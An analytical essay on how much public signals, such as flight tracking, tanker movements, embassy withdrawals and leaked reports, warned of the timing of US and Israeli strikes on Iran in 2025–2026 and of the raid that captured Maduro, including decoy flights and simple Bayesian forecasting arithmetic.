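Israel attacked early on 13 June, hitting nuclear and missile sites and killing senior commanders in their homes. Public warning went back to February, when CNN reported that American intelligence had judged that Israel would probably try to strike Iran's nuclear programme during the year. *New intelligence suggests Israel preparing possible strike on Iranian nuclear facilities* (Sciutto, Lillis and Bertrand, 2025) reported on 20 May that American officials had watched Israel move air munitions and finish an air exercise. The officials cautioned that Israel might only be trying to frighten Iran into concessions, and disagreed about whether it would act.

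The public warning of Israel's strikes on Iran in June 2025 came from intercepted messages and government surveillance that officials leaked to reporters. Commercial satellites and flight trackers contributed little, since Israel could attack from its own airfields without a visible deployment.

In mid-March President Trump had also given Iran 60 days to reach a nuclear agreement, but the deadline was confusing. It fell in mid-May if counted from his letter, and nothing happened then. The deadline was 11 June if the 60 days began with the first round of talks on 12 April.

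The best public signals came on June 11. *Iran Update, June 11, 2025* (Rezaei, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), a daily report from two American research groups, recorded that Washington was preparing to evacuate part of its embassy in Baghdad and had allowed military families to leave bases across the Middle East. A British naval office that advises merchant ships warned of rising military activity in the Gulf. CBS News' *Israel is poised to launch operation on Iran* reported that Washington was withdrawing people because Israel had told American officials it was fully ready to launch the operation, and Washington feared Iranian retaliation against American sites in Iraq. The first bombs fell about 30 hours after the withdrawals became public.

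Other signals pointed to a delay. Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, still planned to meet the Iranians for the next round of talks in Oman on Sunday 15 June. On Thursday, Trump said he didn't want to call an Israeli strike imminent, but that it "could very well happen". He also advised against one, saying a deal was fairly close.

An Israeli official, whose account Berman gives in *How an Israeli-American deception campaign lulled Iran*, said afterwards that much of this was staged. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu decided on the attack on Monday 9 June and spoke to Trump by phone for 40 minutes. Officials then leaked to Israeli television that Trump had told him to drop the idea. On Tuesday Netanyahu announced progress in talks on the hostages in Gaza, which puzzled foreign officials who knew of none. His office later said that two senior Israelis were about to fly out to meet Witkoff, though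 no such meeting was ever scheduled, and that Netanyahu would take his weekend holiday as planned.

This account comes from one unnamed official, who spoke on the day of a military success and had good reason to make the planning look clever. Berman himself thought it was too early to say whether the ruse had worked. The Iranian side offers some support for the account. Al-Quds' *How Trump and Netanyahu Trapped Iran in a Systematic Deception Trap* (2025) relays a New York Times report in which people close to Iran's leaders said they had spent more than a week preparing for an Israeli attack in case the talks failed. They did not expect one before Sunday, and they dismissed reports of an imminent strike as propaganda.

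A careful observer on 12 June could therefore have concluded that Israel was ready and that Washington took the danger seriously enough to move families, but could not have named the day of the attack. The most likely mistake was the one Iran made, assuming that Israel would not attack before Sunday's talks. Counting from the CNN report, the public had about 24 days' warning of an attack. It had about 30 hours' warning of the timing, and that was only an instruction to leave soon. The same reports were less useful for predicting what came next. A source told CBS that American help for Israel was unlikely to include the B-2 bomber, but nine days later the United States sent seven of them.

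### A week of tankers

Israel could not destroy the enrichment plant at Fordow, which lies deep inside a mountain. Only the B-2, an American stealth bomber based at Whiteman in Missouri, could deliver the 30,000-pound bomb made for such targets. The flight from Missouri to Iran takes about 18 hours and requires several refuellings, so after 13 June people watched the refuelling tankers for signs of whether the United States would join the war.

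The War Zone's *Armada Of USAF Tankers Just Deployed East Over Atlantic Spurring Speculation* (2025) counted at least 28 tankers heading east at once on the night of 15 June, far more than a forthcoming exercise in Norway would need. It gave four possible explanations: refuelling Israeli jets, joining the bombing, keeping the Strait of Hormuz open, or building a chain of tankers between the United States and the Middle East. It described the last as perhaps the most likely, and noted that such a chain could refuel B-2s flying to Iran and back, or help American aircraft leave the region quickly.

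The table lists what followed, mostly as reported at the time in The War Zone's *B-2 Bombers Head West Across Pacific Amidst Iran Crisis* (2025), The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Mobilizes F-22s and F-35s* (2025) and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Deploys F-22s as Trump Weighs Strikes on Iran*.

| June 2025 | What the public could see |
|---|---|
| 15–16 | At least 28 tankers cross the Atlantic eastwards; the aircraft carrier Nimitz heads for the Indian Ocean; Trump tells everyone to leave Tehran |
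| 17 | Spotters photograph a dozen F-35 fighters on their way through Britain; warships leave port in Bahrain; Trump demands Iran's "unconditional surrender" |
| 18 | F-22 fighters land in Britain; satellite images show a big American air base in Qatar apparently empty |
| 19 | Whiteman reopens four days early after work on its airfield; six tankers move west to California and Hawaii; Trump says he will decide within two weeks |
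| 20 | Eight F-22s leave Britain, reportedly for Jordan; five American destroyers are in the eastern Mediterranean, up from one; a NOTAM reserves airspace north of Hawaii for refuelling |
| 21 | Tankers and B-2 call signs head west from Missouri |

A sceptic could have pointed to four recent deployments of US warplanes in which the United States did not bomb Iran. Air & Space Forces Magazine noted that the Pentagon had rushed F-22s towards the Middle East in August 2024, and other warplanes just before Iran's attacks on Israel in April and October of that year. *Half of Operational B-2 Force Deploys to Diego Garcia*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, described a Planet Labs image from spring 2025 that showed six B-2s on the Indian Ocean island, about half of the B-2s then fit to fly. Those aircraft bombed the Houthis in Yemen.

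Four cases are too few to give a base rate, and June differed from all of them because Israel was already at war and had wrecked much of Iran's air defence. Still, they show why fighters crossing the Atlantic were not enough to establish that the United States would attack. The American command described the June deployments as defensive, and much of the force would have been needed for defence.

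By Friday 20 June, a careful observer could have concluded that the United States could attack Iran within a day of an order and that the president was openly considering it. The bombers could fly from their home base, so no further deployment was needed. The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Trump had let preparations go ahead without giving the final order. These signs were a strong warning of attack, and by then the warning was five or six days old.

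### The bombers that flew west

At 11:13 on Friday night, Washington time, tankers began leaving Altus Air Force Base in Oklahoma. According to Flightradar24's *Following the fuel*, eight of them flew in two groups towards Missouri, then turned west just south of Whiteman Air Force Base. The lead tanker became the most tracked flight in the world. More tankers took off from California to meet them. Hobbyists listening to air traffic radio heard the call signs MYTEE 11 and MYTEE 21, which they took to be two flights of three B-2s. By 6:37 on Saturday morning, The Aviationist's *B-2 Stealth Bombers Depart Whiteman AFB for Andersen AFB, Guam* (2025) had reported that enthusiasts had confirmed the bombers had left for Guam, in the western Pacific.

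Seven other B-2s had left Missouri at about the same time and flown east with dozens of tankers. The first bomb hit Fordow at 6:40 p.m. Eastern time on Saturday, 2:10 a.m. on Sunday in Iran. At a briefing on Sunday, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the westbound aircraft were a decoy known to "an extremely small number" of people. Iran Watch's *Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2025) is a transcript of the briefing.

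Caine spoke only of tactical surprise, but other accounts describe the decoy flight as aimed at people who track aircraft online. The New York Times' *Shifting views and misdirection* (2025) reports that planners feared the president's posts were giving the attack away, and chose a route over the Pacific that flight trackers could follow. The War Zone's *B-2 Used As Decoy For Iran Strike Mission Is Stuck In Hawaii* (2025) calls the flight a ruse meant to exploit the online tracking community, and suggests that as few as two bombers took part, with enough tankers for a larger group. One of the bombers declared an emergency and landed at Honolulu's civilian airport, where a passenger filmed it from a taxiing airliner.

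The New York Times states that the decoys flew with their transponders on, but Flightradar24 says no B-2 appeared on its network at any point, westbound or eastbound, because none sent the signals its receivers pick up. The observers' own posts support Flightradar24. They tracked the tankers, heard the radio calls and inferred that bombers were with them. So the planners needed only to let ordinary tankers broadcast as usual for observers to notice the decoy flight.

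The tankers did not broadcast their positions on the way east. Flightradar24 first recorded them at 11:35 on Saturday night, five hours after the first bomb, when a group of at least six was near Crete and already on its way home. Another ten appeared near the Azores about six hours later. Tankers of the same types had been publicly trackable when they crossed the Atlantic the previous weekend. According to Flightradar24, military aircraft appear on public maps because their operators want them to.

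News reports made the deception more convincing. At 1:25 on Saturday afternoon The War Zone added to its article that Reuters, NBC and the Wall Street Journal were all citing officials who said the bombers were going to Guam. One official said there were no orders to send them beyond Guam, and others told the Journal that nobody had ordered a strike on Iran. The bombers that would carry out the strike were then about five hours from Fordow. So few people knew of the plan that those officials may have believed what they said.

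The people tracking the bombers were reasonably careful. The War Zone's article reported that there was no clear sign of whether the bombers would attack, and that B-2s could reach Iran without stopping. It also noted that they had refuelled straight after take-off, which might mean they carried a heavy load of bombs. A stop in the Pacific was plausible because the spring deployment had used Diego Garcia, and one route there passes through Guam. A photograph posted on 21 June gave public evidence for the other route, showing a dozen tankers on the ramp at Lajes in the Azores, halfway across the Atlantic.

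Someone who saw the decoy flight's westbound tankers and forecast a strike on Iran within three days would have been right, with about 19 hours of lead time, even though those aircraft took no part in the attack. A more careful forecaster, reasoning that bombers bound for Guam would need another day or two to reach Iran, would have gotten the night wrong. A fair score for warning of timing is zero hours, because the sighting was not real evidence of when the attack would come.

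Nobody has shown that the decoy flight over the Pacific deceived Iran. As far as Caine knew, Iran's fighters did not take off and its missile batteries did not fire. But the bombers were stealthy, other decoys and escorting fighters flew ahead of them, and Israel had spent nine days destroying Iran's air defences, so Iran might not have responded even without the Pacific flight.

### What "two weeks" was worth

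The other deception was a statement that Trump's press secretary read out on Thursday 19 June. It said that, because of a substantial chance of negotiations, Trump would decide on a strike "within the next two weeks". He ordered the mission at about 5 p.m. on Friday, less than 30 hours later. *It was a headfake* (Axios, 2025) quotes one adviser who called the statement a headfake and another who said Trump wanted to buy time.

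Accounts differ on when Trump decided to attack. According to the New York Times, he had largely made up his mind by Tuesday 17 June. Axios dates the decision to Thursday, but quotes an Israeli official who said that by the time of the statement Trump already knew exactly when the attack would happen. An American official told Axios that Trump would have cancelled at any minute if diplomacy had opened up. He had cancelled a strike on Iran at the last moment in 2019. Axios also remarks that his aides try hard to present him as in total command, so it would suit them if real hesitation were later taken for deliberate deception.

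The dispute matters less to a forecaster than it might seem, because Trump often gave himself two weeks for decisions when he had no clear plan. He might have used the phrase if he was undecided, if he was bluffing, or if the bombers were about to leave. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the phrase should hardly change the forecast, though many people changed theirs a good deal. On Saturday Trump sat in the Situation Room and saw the media still describing him as undecided, which, an official told Axios, made him confident that the attack would succeed.

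Both June attacks came when the public had reason to feel safe. Israel struck two days before scheduled talks, and the United States struck two days into a two-week pause. One way to guard against this is to disregard reassurances from a government whose forces are in position, but that also means ignoring sincere offers to negotiate.

Washington's protective measures gave no better clue to the night of the strikes. According to OSAC's *Security Alert* (2025), an American government notice, more staff left the Baghdad embassy on 21 and 22 June, but as a continuation of departures that began on 12 June. Such measures can reveal the date of an attack only if whoever orders them knows it, and Caine said that commanders had raised their defences because the general risk was growing, not because they knew of the operation.

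### The build-up in the Caribbean

The US campaign against Maduro was publicly visible for months before the raid. In August 2025 the United States doubled its reward for his arrest to $50 million and sent destroyers and ships carrying Marines to the southern Caribbean. On 2 September it began destroying boats that it accused of carrying drugs. Trump repeatedly threatened strikes on Venezuelan territory, and Maduro called the operation a thinly veiled attempt to remove him, as the Associated Press' *A timeline of U.S. military escalation against Venezuela leading to Maduro's capture* (2026) recounts.

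Warships are not required to broadcast their positions on AIS, so observers found them in free European satellite images, in photographs from Caribbean ports and in the Navy's own announcements. F-35 fighters reached Puerto Rico in September, and images showed crews clearing the runways of Roosevelt Roads, a naval base there that had closed two decades earlier. The aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford joined in November, and the total force passed 15,000 people, which was plenty for air strikes but far too few to occupy Venezuela, a country of nearly 30 million.

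Some sightings pointed towards a raid. In October 2025 people filmed American special operations helicopters flying off Trinidad, close to the Venezuelan coast, and trackers found a converted cargo ship used as a floating base for special forces. Such units can seize a person, but they also rescue pilots and board ships, so the sightings suggested more possible missions than they ruled out.

The Pentagon chose when its aircraft flew with their transponders on. B-52 bombers appeared on public flight-tracking maps off Venezuela on 15 October, and a large online audience watched two Navy fighters over the Gulf of Venezuela on 9 December. These flights were meant to be seen, as a form of pressure. Three days after the fighters' flight, a JetBlue airliner leaving Curaçao had to stop its climb to avoid an Air Force tanker that was flying with its transponder off.

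The airspace warnings were public but hard to interpret. On 21 November the Federal Aviation Administration warned airlines of a hazardous situation over Venezuela, and several stopped flying there. Eight days later Trump declared the country's airspace closed "in its entirety". In December American forces seized an oil tanker, and Trump announced a blockade of tankers under sanctions. Each step looked like the last before a war, and journalists or commentators said several times that war was about to start.

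| Date | Public warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | The Miami Herald reports that strikes on military sites could come within days or even hours | Trump denies it the same day; no strikes on those sites |
| 22 November | Officials tell Reuters that a new phase of operations will start within days, probably with covert action | No attack becomes public for about a month |
| 29 November | Trump's closure of the airspace leads many people to expect bombing | He tells reporters the next day not to read anything into it |
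| 17 December | The commentator Tucker Carlson says Congress has heard that Trump will announce a war that evening | Trump's speech is mostly about the economy |

All four warnings were false alarms by the definition used for the other cases. In late December Trump disclosed a strike on a dock in Venezuela, so the threat of attacks on land was real, but none of the warnings had the timing right.

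At least one apparent false alarm may have been closer to correct than it looked. According to Firstpost, Caine said that the forces for the raid were ready by early December, days after Trump closed the airspace. The operation then waited for the right conditions, including the weather. Fortune (2026) quotes Trump as saying that the raid was planned for four days earlier, then three, then two. A forecaster who predicted on 30 December that the attack would come that night might have been right about the plan and still raised a false alarm. Many of the older attacks that Whaley studied were also postponed.

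### The last day

Apart from some well-timed bets on Maduro's removal, very little public information distinguished Friday 2 January 2026, the eve of the raid, from the previous thirty days. The fleet was where it had been for weeks. Maduro had said in an interview broadcast the day before that he was ready to discuss drug trafficking with Washington, and on Friday he received a Chinese envoy in Caracas.

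Trump gave the order at 10:46 p.m. in Washington. More than 150 aircraft took off from bases and ships across the hemisphere, and helicopters flew in low over the water and reached Maduro's compound at 1:01 a.m. The helicopters were back over the sea at 3:29, and Trump announced the capture at 4:21, according to Axios' *How the operation to take out Venezuela's Maduro unfolded* (2026). The U.S. aviation authority barred American civil aircraft from Venezuelan airspace only around the time the attack began, citing "ongoing military activity", when residents of Caracas were already filming explosions. For anyone outside the government, the notice confirmed the attack but gave almost no warning of it.

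The preparations that would have revealed the target and method were secret. A small CIA team had spent months in Venezuela following Maduro's movements. Firstpost adds that someone close to him supplied information and that troops rehearsed in Kentucky on a replica of his house. Commercial images became useful after the raid, when CSIS's *Imagery from Venezuela Shows a Surgical Strike, Not Shock and Awe* (2026) used them to estimate the damage at four sites. US forces took Maduro to the Iwo Jima, one of the ships the public had been following since the summer.

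Some journalists seem to have known in advance. Semafor, an American news site, reported on the day of the raid that the New York Times and the Washington Post had learned of it shortly before it began and had delayed publishing to avoid endangering troops. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, thanked news organisations that had received leaks and not published them. The Times's executive editor, Joseph Kahn, denied that his paper had verified details of the operation or had withheld an article at the government's request.

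If editors do hold back this kind of report, the public record will include vague stories about strikes in the coming days but omit firm stories about strikes that night. Counting published warnings would then understate what reporters knew, and an evening without such reports would be weak evidence that no attack was imminent.

A careful observer on 2 January could have concluded that more American attacks on Venezuela were likely within weeks, but had no good reason to expect one that night in particular, and little reason to expect troops to take Maduro alive and leave. The public had about nine weeks' warning of an attack counting from the Miami Herald's report, or four months counting from the first boat strike, but no warning of its timing.

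### How an attacker uses a watched signal

The decoy flight relied on observers inferring from westbound tankers that bombers were probably also heading west, and that Iran would therefore probably not be hit that night. The strength of that inference depends on what planners do when they know people are watching.

An example with invented numbers makes this concrete. Suppose an observer gives a 20% chance to a strike that night by the eastern route, and suppose tankers are seen going west on 10% of nights when no such strike is coming. If planners never use decoys, westbound tankers might appear by coincidence on 1% of the nights when there is a strike:

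P(strike tonight | tankers go west) = (0.01 × 0.20) / (0.01 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80) = 0.002 / 0.082 ≈ 2%

If planners send decoys west before half of their eastern strikes, the same sighting has the opposite meaning:

P(strike tonight | tankers go west) = (0.50 × 0.20) / (0.50 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80) = 0.10 / 0.18 ≈ 56%

Observers see the same dots on the map in both cases. The difference between 2% and 56% comes from a guess about the habits of a few officers, which trackers had little reason to consider before June 2025. Now that they have reason to, a planner can exploit this too by sending real bombers along a route that trackers have learned to dismiss.

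The absence of tankers over the Atlantic on a public flight tracker is almost no evidence against a coming strike, because crews can switch off their transponders and receivers cover the ocean poorly. A military aircraft that does appear is better read as one its air force has allowed people to see.

Parked aircraft are harder to dismiss as evidence. The tankers at Lajes were visible in a photograph whether or not their transponders were on, and the bombers would have run out of fuel without tankers somewhere along the route. The westbound decoy tied up about a dozen tankers and perhaps two bombers for a day, whereas sending the main tanker fleet to the wrong ocean would have made the attack impossible. The public evidence in June 2025 was therefore sound on readiness but useless for predicting the night of the attack. Analysts would do better to give more weight to movements that an attacker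 cannot fake without jeopardizing the attack.

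## The US–Israeli attack on Iran, February 2026

On the morning of Saturday 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, at his compound in Tehran. In June 2025 the Americans had needed seven bombers from Missouri and a single night. This time they wanted a force that could fight for several weeks, so they first had to send carriers, fighters and air defences to the region, largely in public view. People who followed the build-up had good reason to expect an attack, but many of them had also expected one on dates when nothing happened.

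### The January alarm

Protests over rising prices began in Iran on 28 December 2025. Trump warned that the United States would intervene if the Iranian government killed protesters, and the government went on to kill thousands. On Wednesday 14 January, diplomats said that some personnel had been advised to leave Al Udeid, the largest American base in the region, by that evening, according to Reuters' *Some personnel were advised to leave U.S. military base in Qatar* (2026). Two European officials expected an American strike within 24 hours, and Iran closed its airspace, according to Chase Tactical's *Iran Closes Airspace Amid Warnings of Imminent US Attack*. Several airlines cancelled flights to the region. But Flightradar24 told reporters that traffic over Iran was still normal that Wednesday before the closure, according to The New Arab's *'Imminent US strikes' on Iran cause MENA flight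 chaos*.

In June 2025 a similar withdrawal of staff had come about 30 hours before Israel's attack. In January no attack followed, so the warning was a false alarm. Officials later said that it had been close to correct, and one American told Axios, "It was really close" (quoted in Daily Sabah, *Trump shelved Iran attack after ally warnings, diplomatic breakthrough*). *How Trump decided to go to war* (Mazzetti, Barnes and colleagues, New York Times, 2026) reports that Netanyahu phoned Trump that same day and asked him to wait until Israel had finished preparing its defences, and that Trump agreed.

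Observers had one good reason to doubt the alarm, because no aircraft carrier was in the region. Two days after the alarm, the Abraham Lincoln was still in the South China Sea, more than a week's sailing away, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Its absence made a long campaign much less likely but did little to rule out a single night of missile strikes, which is roughly what American officials say they were ready to launch.

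### Six weeks of build-up

The public part of the table below comes mostly from The War Zone's *Final Pieces Moving Into Place For Potential Attack On Iran*, Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering Storm* (2026) and Dahm's *Heading for war?* (2026). The last column comes from Mazzetti and colleagues and from Axios' *U.S. and Israel delayed original Iran strike by a week, officials say* (2026), both published after the war began.

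| 2026 | What the public could see | What officials disclosed later |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | The Abraham Lincoln and its escorts reach the Arabian Sea | Joint planning with Israel continues |
| 11–13 February | Netanyahu visits the White House; the carrier Gerald R. Ford leaves the Caribbean for the Middle East | The two leaders discuss possible dates |
| 16–17 February | 18 F-35s leave Britain for Jordan; six F-22s land in Britain; 36 F-16s are on the move; both sides report progress at talks in Geneva | Planners prepare to strike on Saturday 21 February |
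| 18–20 February | Tankers stream through the Azores; the Ford passes Gibraltar; CBS reports a possible attack from the 21st | Trump reviews options for a limited strike and a larger campaign |
| 21 February | No attack | Weather and coordination problems delay the strike |
| 24–26 February | 11 F-22s land in Israel; 38 more fighters reach Britain; a third round of talks in Geneva ends without a deal | Officials move the attack from the 25th to the 26th, then to the 27th |
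| 27 February | Trump says he is "not happy with the negotiation" | Trump has already given the order |

On 17 February The War Zone wrote that it had expected to see these movements before a sustained operation and had not seen them until then. This makes its judgement more credible, because the site had found the earlier deployments insufficient by the same standard. By the following week the Washington Post had counted more than 150 American aircraft moving to Europe and the Middle East since the 17th, according to *US Deploys F-22 Fighter Jets to Southern Israel*.

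The build-up included scarce support aircraft. A Chinese company, MizarVision, published satellite images of Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia that showed at least 15 tankers and six E-3s, the ageing radar aircraft that direct air battles. The Aviationist (2026) considered the E-3s among the most revealing parts of the build-up, but noted that they would be needed just as much to defend against Iranian retaliation. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, also described the forces as protection against an Iranian attack, according to Argus Media's *US steps up military buildup against Iran* (2026).

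After the attack, Barbara Leaf, a former senior American diplomat, told the New York Times that the second carrier had convinced her the United States would strike, because Washington did not need it for more leverage in the talks. The War Zone wrote in February that the same ships would also make Trump's threats more credible, and so might help him get a deal.

News from Geneva made an attack look less likely. On 17 February Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, announced agreement on a set of guiding principles, and an American official said that Iran would send detailed proposals within two weeks. American crude oil fell to about $62 a barrel that day, so oil traders seem to have given more weight to Araghchi's announcement than to the fighters over the Atlantic. That week an adviser to Trump told Axios that there was a 90% chance of military action "in the next few weeks". The attack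 came later that month, which gives the adviser's forecast a Brier score of 0.01.

### Four days, from a single precedent

The best-known forecast of the attack's date was based on F-22 movements. F-22s had landed at Lakenheath, an air base in eastern England, on 18 June 2025, and the first American bomb fell on Iran early on 22 June, local time. When F-22s crossed the Atlantic again on 17 February 2026, the analyst Oliver Alexander pointed to the earlier four-day gap, which implied an attack on 21 February. He added that the Air Force doesn't send these aircraft forward to leave them waiting for long. The War Zone repeated the comparison, and Small Wars Journal called it a precise precedent.

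The attack came 11 days after the crossing, so the forecast was wrong. But 21 February was also the date American and Israeli planners were then preparing for, according to Axios. The observers may have been right about the plan but wrong about the date because weather delayed the attack, as anyone who predicted the Caracas raid a few days early would have been.

A match with a cancelled plan is still weak evidence. The F-22s were in England on 21 February and did not leave for Israel until the 24th, whereas in June 2025 they had left Britain two days after landing. Anyone relying on the precedent could have noticed by the 20th that the aircraft were not following it. They reached Israel exactly four days before the attack, so the rule can be made to fit afterwards by counting from the second flight, but a rule that allows a choice of starting points will fit many dates.

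The comparison also left out the crossings that no strike followed. F-22s flew to Qatar in June 2019 and towards the region again in August 2024, and the United States did not bomb Iran either time. Counting only jets from Langley, in Virginia, that landed at Lakenheath, in England, would make the June 2025 case unique. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Amasses More Airpower in Middle East with Dozens of Fighters* noted that this had last happened just before the June strikes. But there is no obvious reason for a stop in England to matter more than the aircraft or the destination.

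Laplace's rule, a standard way of estimating a probability from a handful of cases, shows how much this choice matters. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record:

P(strike after a crossing) = (strikes + 1) / (crossings + 2)

Based on June 2025 alone, the estimate is 2/3, or 67%. Adding 2019 and 2024 lowers it to 2/5, or 40%. Neither figure is very reliable, and in February 2026 the carriers and the 150 aircraft were better evidence of a coming attack than any history of F-22 flights.

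One precedent says even less about the date. Suppose that a strike is certain, that it has the same chance of coming on each day after the fighters cross, and that the only evidence about the average wait is one wait of four days. Bayes' rule, with a starting assumption that favours no particular length of wait, then gives:

P(wait is longer than t days) = 4 / (4 + t)

The strike has a 50% chance of coming within four days of the crossing, but only about a 13% chance of coming between three and five days after it, and about a 27% chance of taking more than 11 days. The June case could therefore support a forecast of "probably within a couple of weeks", which turned out to be right, but not a forecast of a particular Saturday.

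There was also reason to expect a longer wait than in June. In June, the F-22s had joined a war that Israel had been fighting for five days, to escort one raid. In February the Pentagon was assembling a force for a campaign of weeks, and it was still moving fighters across the Atlantic on the 26th. The Aviationist wrote that day that the necessary forces seemed to be in place, but there was "no public evidence" that an order was imminent.

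### How long ago the date was fixed

If the governments chose 28 February weeks earlier, the F-22 crossing could only have revealed the date by accident. According to The Cradle (2026), an Israeli defence official told Reuters on the day of the attack that the operation had been planned for months and the launch date decided weeks before. Two Israeli sources also told The Jerusalem Post that the date had been set well in advance, although most members of Israel's security cabinet received final confirmation only on Friday morning.

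Other accounts contradict the story of a settled plan. Another article in The Jerusalem Post called it "revisionist history" and put the turning point on Thursday 26 February, after the last talks in Geneva. The News International reports that the original plan was to attack in late March or early April. *Trump approved Iran operation after Netanyahu argued for joint killing of Khamenei*, by Banco, Slattery and Lubell, reports that Trump had approved the idea of an operation, but less than 48 hours before the attack had still not decided when, or in what circumstances, to join it.

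The accounts fit together fairly well if the plan was old and the date kept moving. Officials had a provisional date on 21 February, and then three more in the following week. The final hour depended on secret intelligence that nobody could have learned from a flight tracker. It showed that Khamenei and other leaders, who were due to meet at his compound on Saturday, would meet in the morning instead of the evening. European Pravda's *Axios learns of Trump-Netanyahu call after which they decided to attack Iran* (2026) reports, citing Axios's sources, that Netanyahu told Trump on 23 February about the meeting, which the CIA then confirmed. The New York Times reports that the CIA found out first and told Israel.

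Officials also disagree on whether the last talks were a deception. One Israeli official told Axios that the Geneva meeting was meant to fill the time until the new date, and another said that Trump could have postponed again if the meeting had gone well. Two American officials denied that it was a ruse. Israeli and American planners did want to look unready, because they feared that Khamenei would move to a bunker. Rubio had announced a visit to Jerusalem for 28 February, and the Ford was due in Haifa on Monday 2 March, so news readers had two apparent reasons to expect a quiet weekend.

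The closest thing to a warning of when the attack would come was an email on Friday 27 February, in which Mike Huckabee, the US ambassador to Israel, told embassy staff that anyone who wanted to leave should do so that day. Trump ordered the attack that afternoon, and the first missiles landed about ten hours later. Iran's leaders had seen many signs of an attack but thought it unlikely in daylight, four Iranian officials told the New York Times, and they met above ground.

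From 17 February, a careful observer could have concluded that an American attack was more likely than not within weeks. The strongest evidence therefore gave 11 days' warning. Counting from the January alarm would give six weeks, but that warning's stated period had expired before the attack. The public had at most a day's warning of when the attack would come, and only if it heard about the embassy.

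### What the ships showed

Shipowners had money at stake, so their behaviour might have revealed what well-informed people expected. *Strait Of Hormuz watch amid Iran conflict risk* (2026), by the cargo-tracking company Kpler, shows that most carried on as usual. Gulf states other than Iran exported crude in February at close to the pace of November and December, about 14.3 million barrels a day. The number of very large empty tankers waiting outside the Gulf rose to 96 on 17 February, the most since the previous July, then fell below 90, which suggests that ships were still going in to load.

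At least five very large tankers turned back or changed their plans on 28 February, but only after the bombing began. One, the KHK Empress, had already entered the Gulf with part of a cargo for India and was heading to Iraq for the rest when it turned round and made for the Strait of Hormuz at full speed. The owners either had no useful warning or did not act on it. Breaking a charter is expensive, so a shipowner who saw a 20% chance of war might well sail anyway, and normal traffic was therefore only weak evidence that no attack was coming.

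Iran's own terminals, by contrast, loaded nearly 27 million barrels in the week of 16–22 February, compared with about 10 million in a normal week, and onshore stocks fell by almost 7 million barrels between 10 and 27 February. Iran may have wanted its oil at sea before anyone bombed the storage tanks, though Kpler does not offer this explanation. If so, the surge showed that Tehran took the threat seriously, not that it knew Washington's intentions. The surge was also hard to see because nearly all of the ships had their AIS switched off, and Kpler had to check the loadings against satellite images.

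Kpler also found renewed interference with satellite navigation around the Gulf in the days before the attack. Ships broadcast positions miles from where they were, sometimes inland. Jamming can protect a base or a port against drones and guided missiles, so it is a plausible sign that somebody expected fighting. But Kpler identified no culprit, and earlier episodes had passed without a war. The interference also corrupted the data trackers would have used to look for other signs. Kpler published this analysis on 28 February, after the strikes had begun, and anyone without a subscription learned of the loadings and the jamming only then.

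### The same signals after the ceasefire

Iran and the United States agreed a two-week ceasefire on 8 April, which Washington later extended indefinitely. ItaMilRadar's *USAF A-10 Redeployment to the Middle East Continues After Ceasefire with Iran* (2026) recorded tankers escorting 12 A-10 attack aircraft from Britain towards the Middle East hours after the ceasefire was announced. Such deployments take days to organise, so an air force may well complete one after the reason for it has gone.

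On the first day of the war, ItaMilRadar, an Italian site that follows military flights, wrote that tankers are "often the clearest indicator of intent". That idea was tested in June, when American tankers, by then based at Tel Aviv's main airport, flew over the Gulf regularly and observers repeatedly took their flights for preparations to strike. American forces hit Iranian coastal radars on 6 June, but in response to drones that Iran had just launched, according to Elimam, Choukeir and Stewart (2026), in *US strikes Iranian sites after Iran launches drones*.

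| 2026 | Signal | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | A Russian report has two US tankers circling near Iranian airspace | No new air campaign; a memorandum extending the ceasefire on 17 June |
| 11 June | Trackers count seven or eight tankers and an E-3 flying from Tel Aviv and Gulf bases | The same memorandum, six days later |
| 26 June | One US tanker crosses the Emirates and another heads towards an Iranian island, after Iran complains of Israeli aircraft | The ceasefire lasts 12 more days |
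| 8 July | Seven tankers fly between European and Mediterranean bases, some circling between Crete and Cyprus | Fighting had already resumed |

The evidence for the first two alarms is poor. The 9 June report came from an unnamed air traffic source, quoted by the Russian state news agency TASS and relayed by the Russian site Life.ru. Monexus (2026) based its account of 11 June mainly on posts by anonymous trackers. It said the flights were exactly what would precede sustained strikes on Iran, but allowed that they might be for deterrence or defence, and told readers to watch the next 24 to 48 hours. On 26 June bne IntelliNews' *US Stratotanker from Tel Aviv over Gulf* (2026) was more careful, reporting that the flight data showed no link between the tanker and the aircraft Iran was complaining about, and that American tankers routinely flew across the region.

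Tankers were a stronger warning sign in February than in June. In February the fleet was still arriving, and dozens of aircraft over the Azores were a large change from the month before. By June tankers were over the Gulf on quiet days as well as dangerous ones, so seeing one there was little evidence of an impending attack (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

Public signals were misleading when the ceasefire collapsed. American B-52 bombers had left Britain for home on 1 July, and tankers had moved from the Middle East back to Europe. On Tuesday 7 July Iran attacked three ships in the Strait of Hormuz, American forces retaliated, and the next day both sides declared the ceasefire over. The tankers started to return only after that exchange, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. TANKERS RETURN* (2026). Al Jazeera's open source unit compared the seven tankers of 8 July with flights it had tracked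 on 24 February, Iran Press News reported, but by then the fighting had already resumed. *F-22 Raptors Arrive In England After Deployment To Israel For Iran War* (Altman, 2026) reports that ten F-22s left Israel on 10 July and landed in England on their way home, although the two sides were still trading attacks that week. An observer watching for a build-up would have missed the renewed fighting, because the trigger was an Iranian attack on shipping and the United States already had enough aircraft nearby to respond.

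The same thing happened in September. American forces destroyed five Iranian oil tankers on the 8th, and news of the strikes came out together with news that more fighters were on their way, in Gordon (2026), *US Strikes Iranian Oil Tankers Again, More Fighter Jets En Route*.

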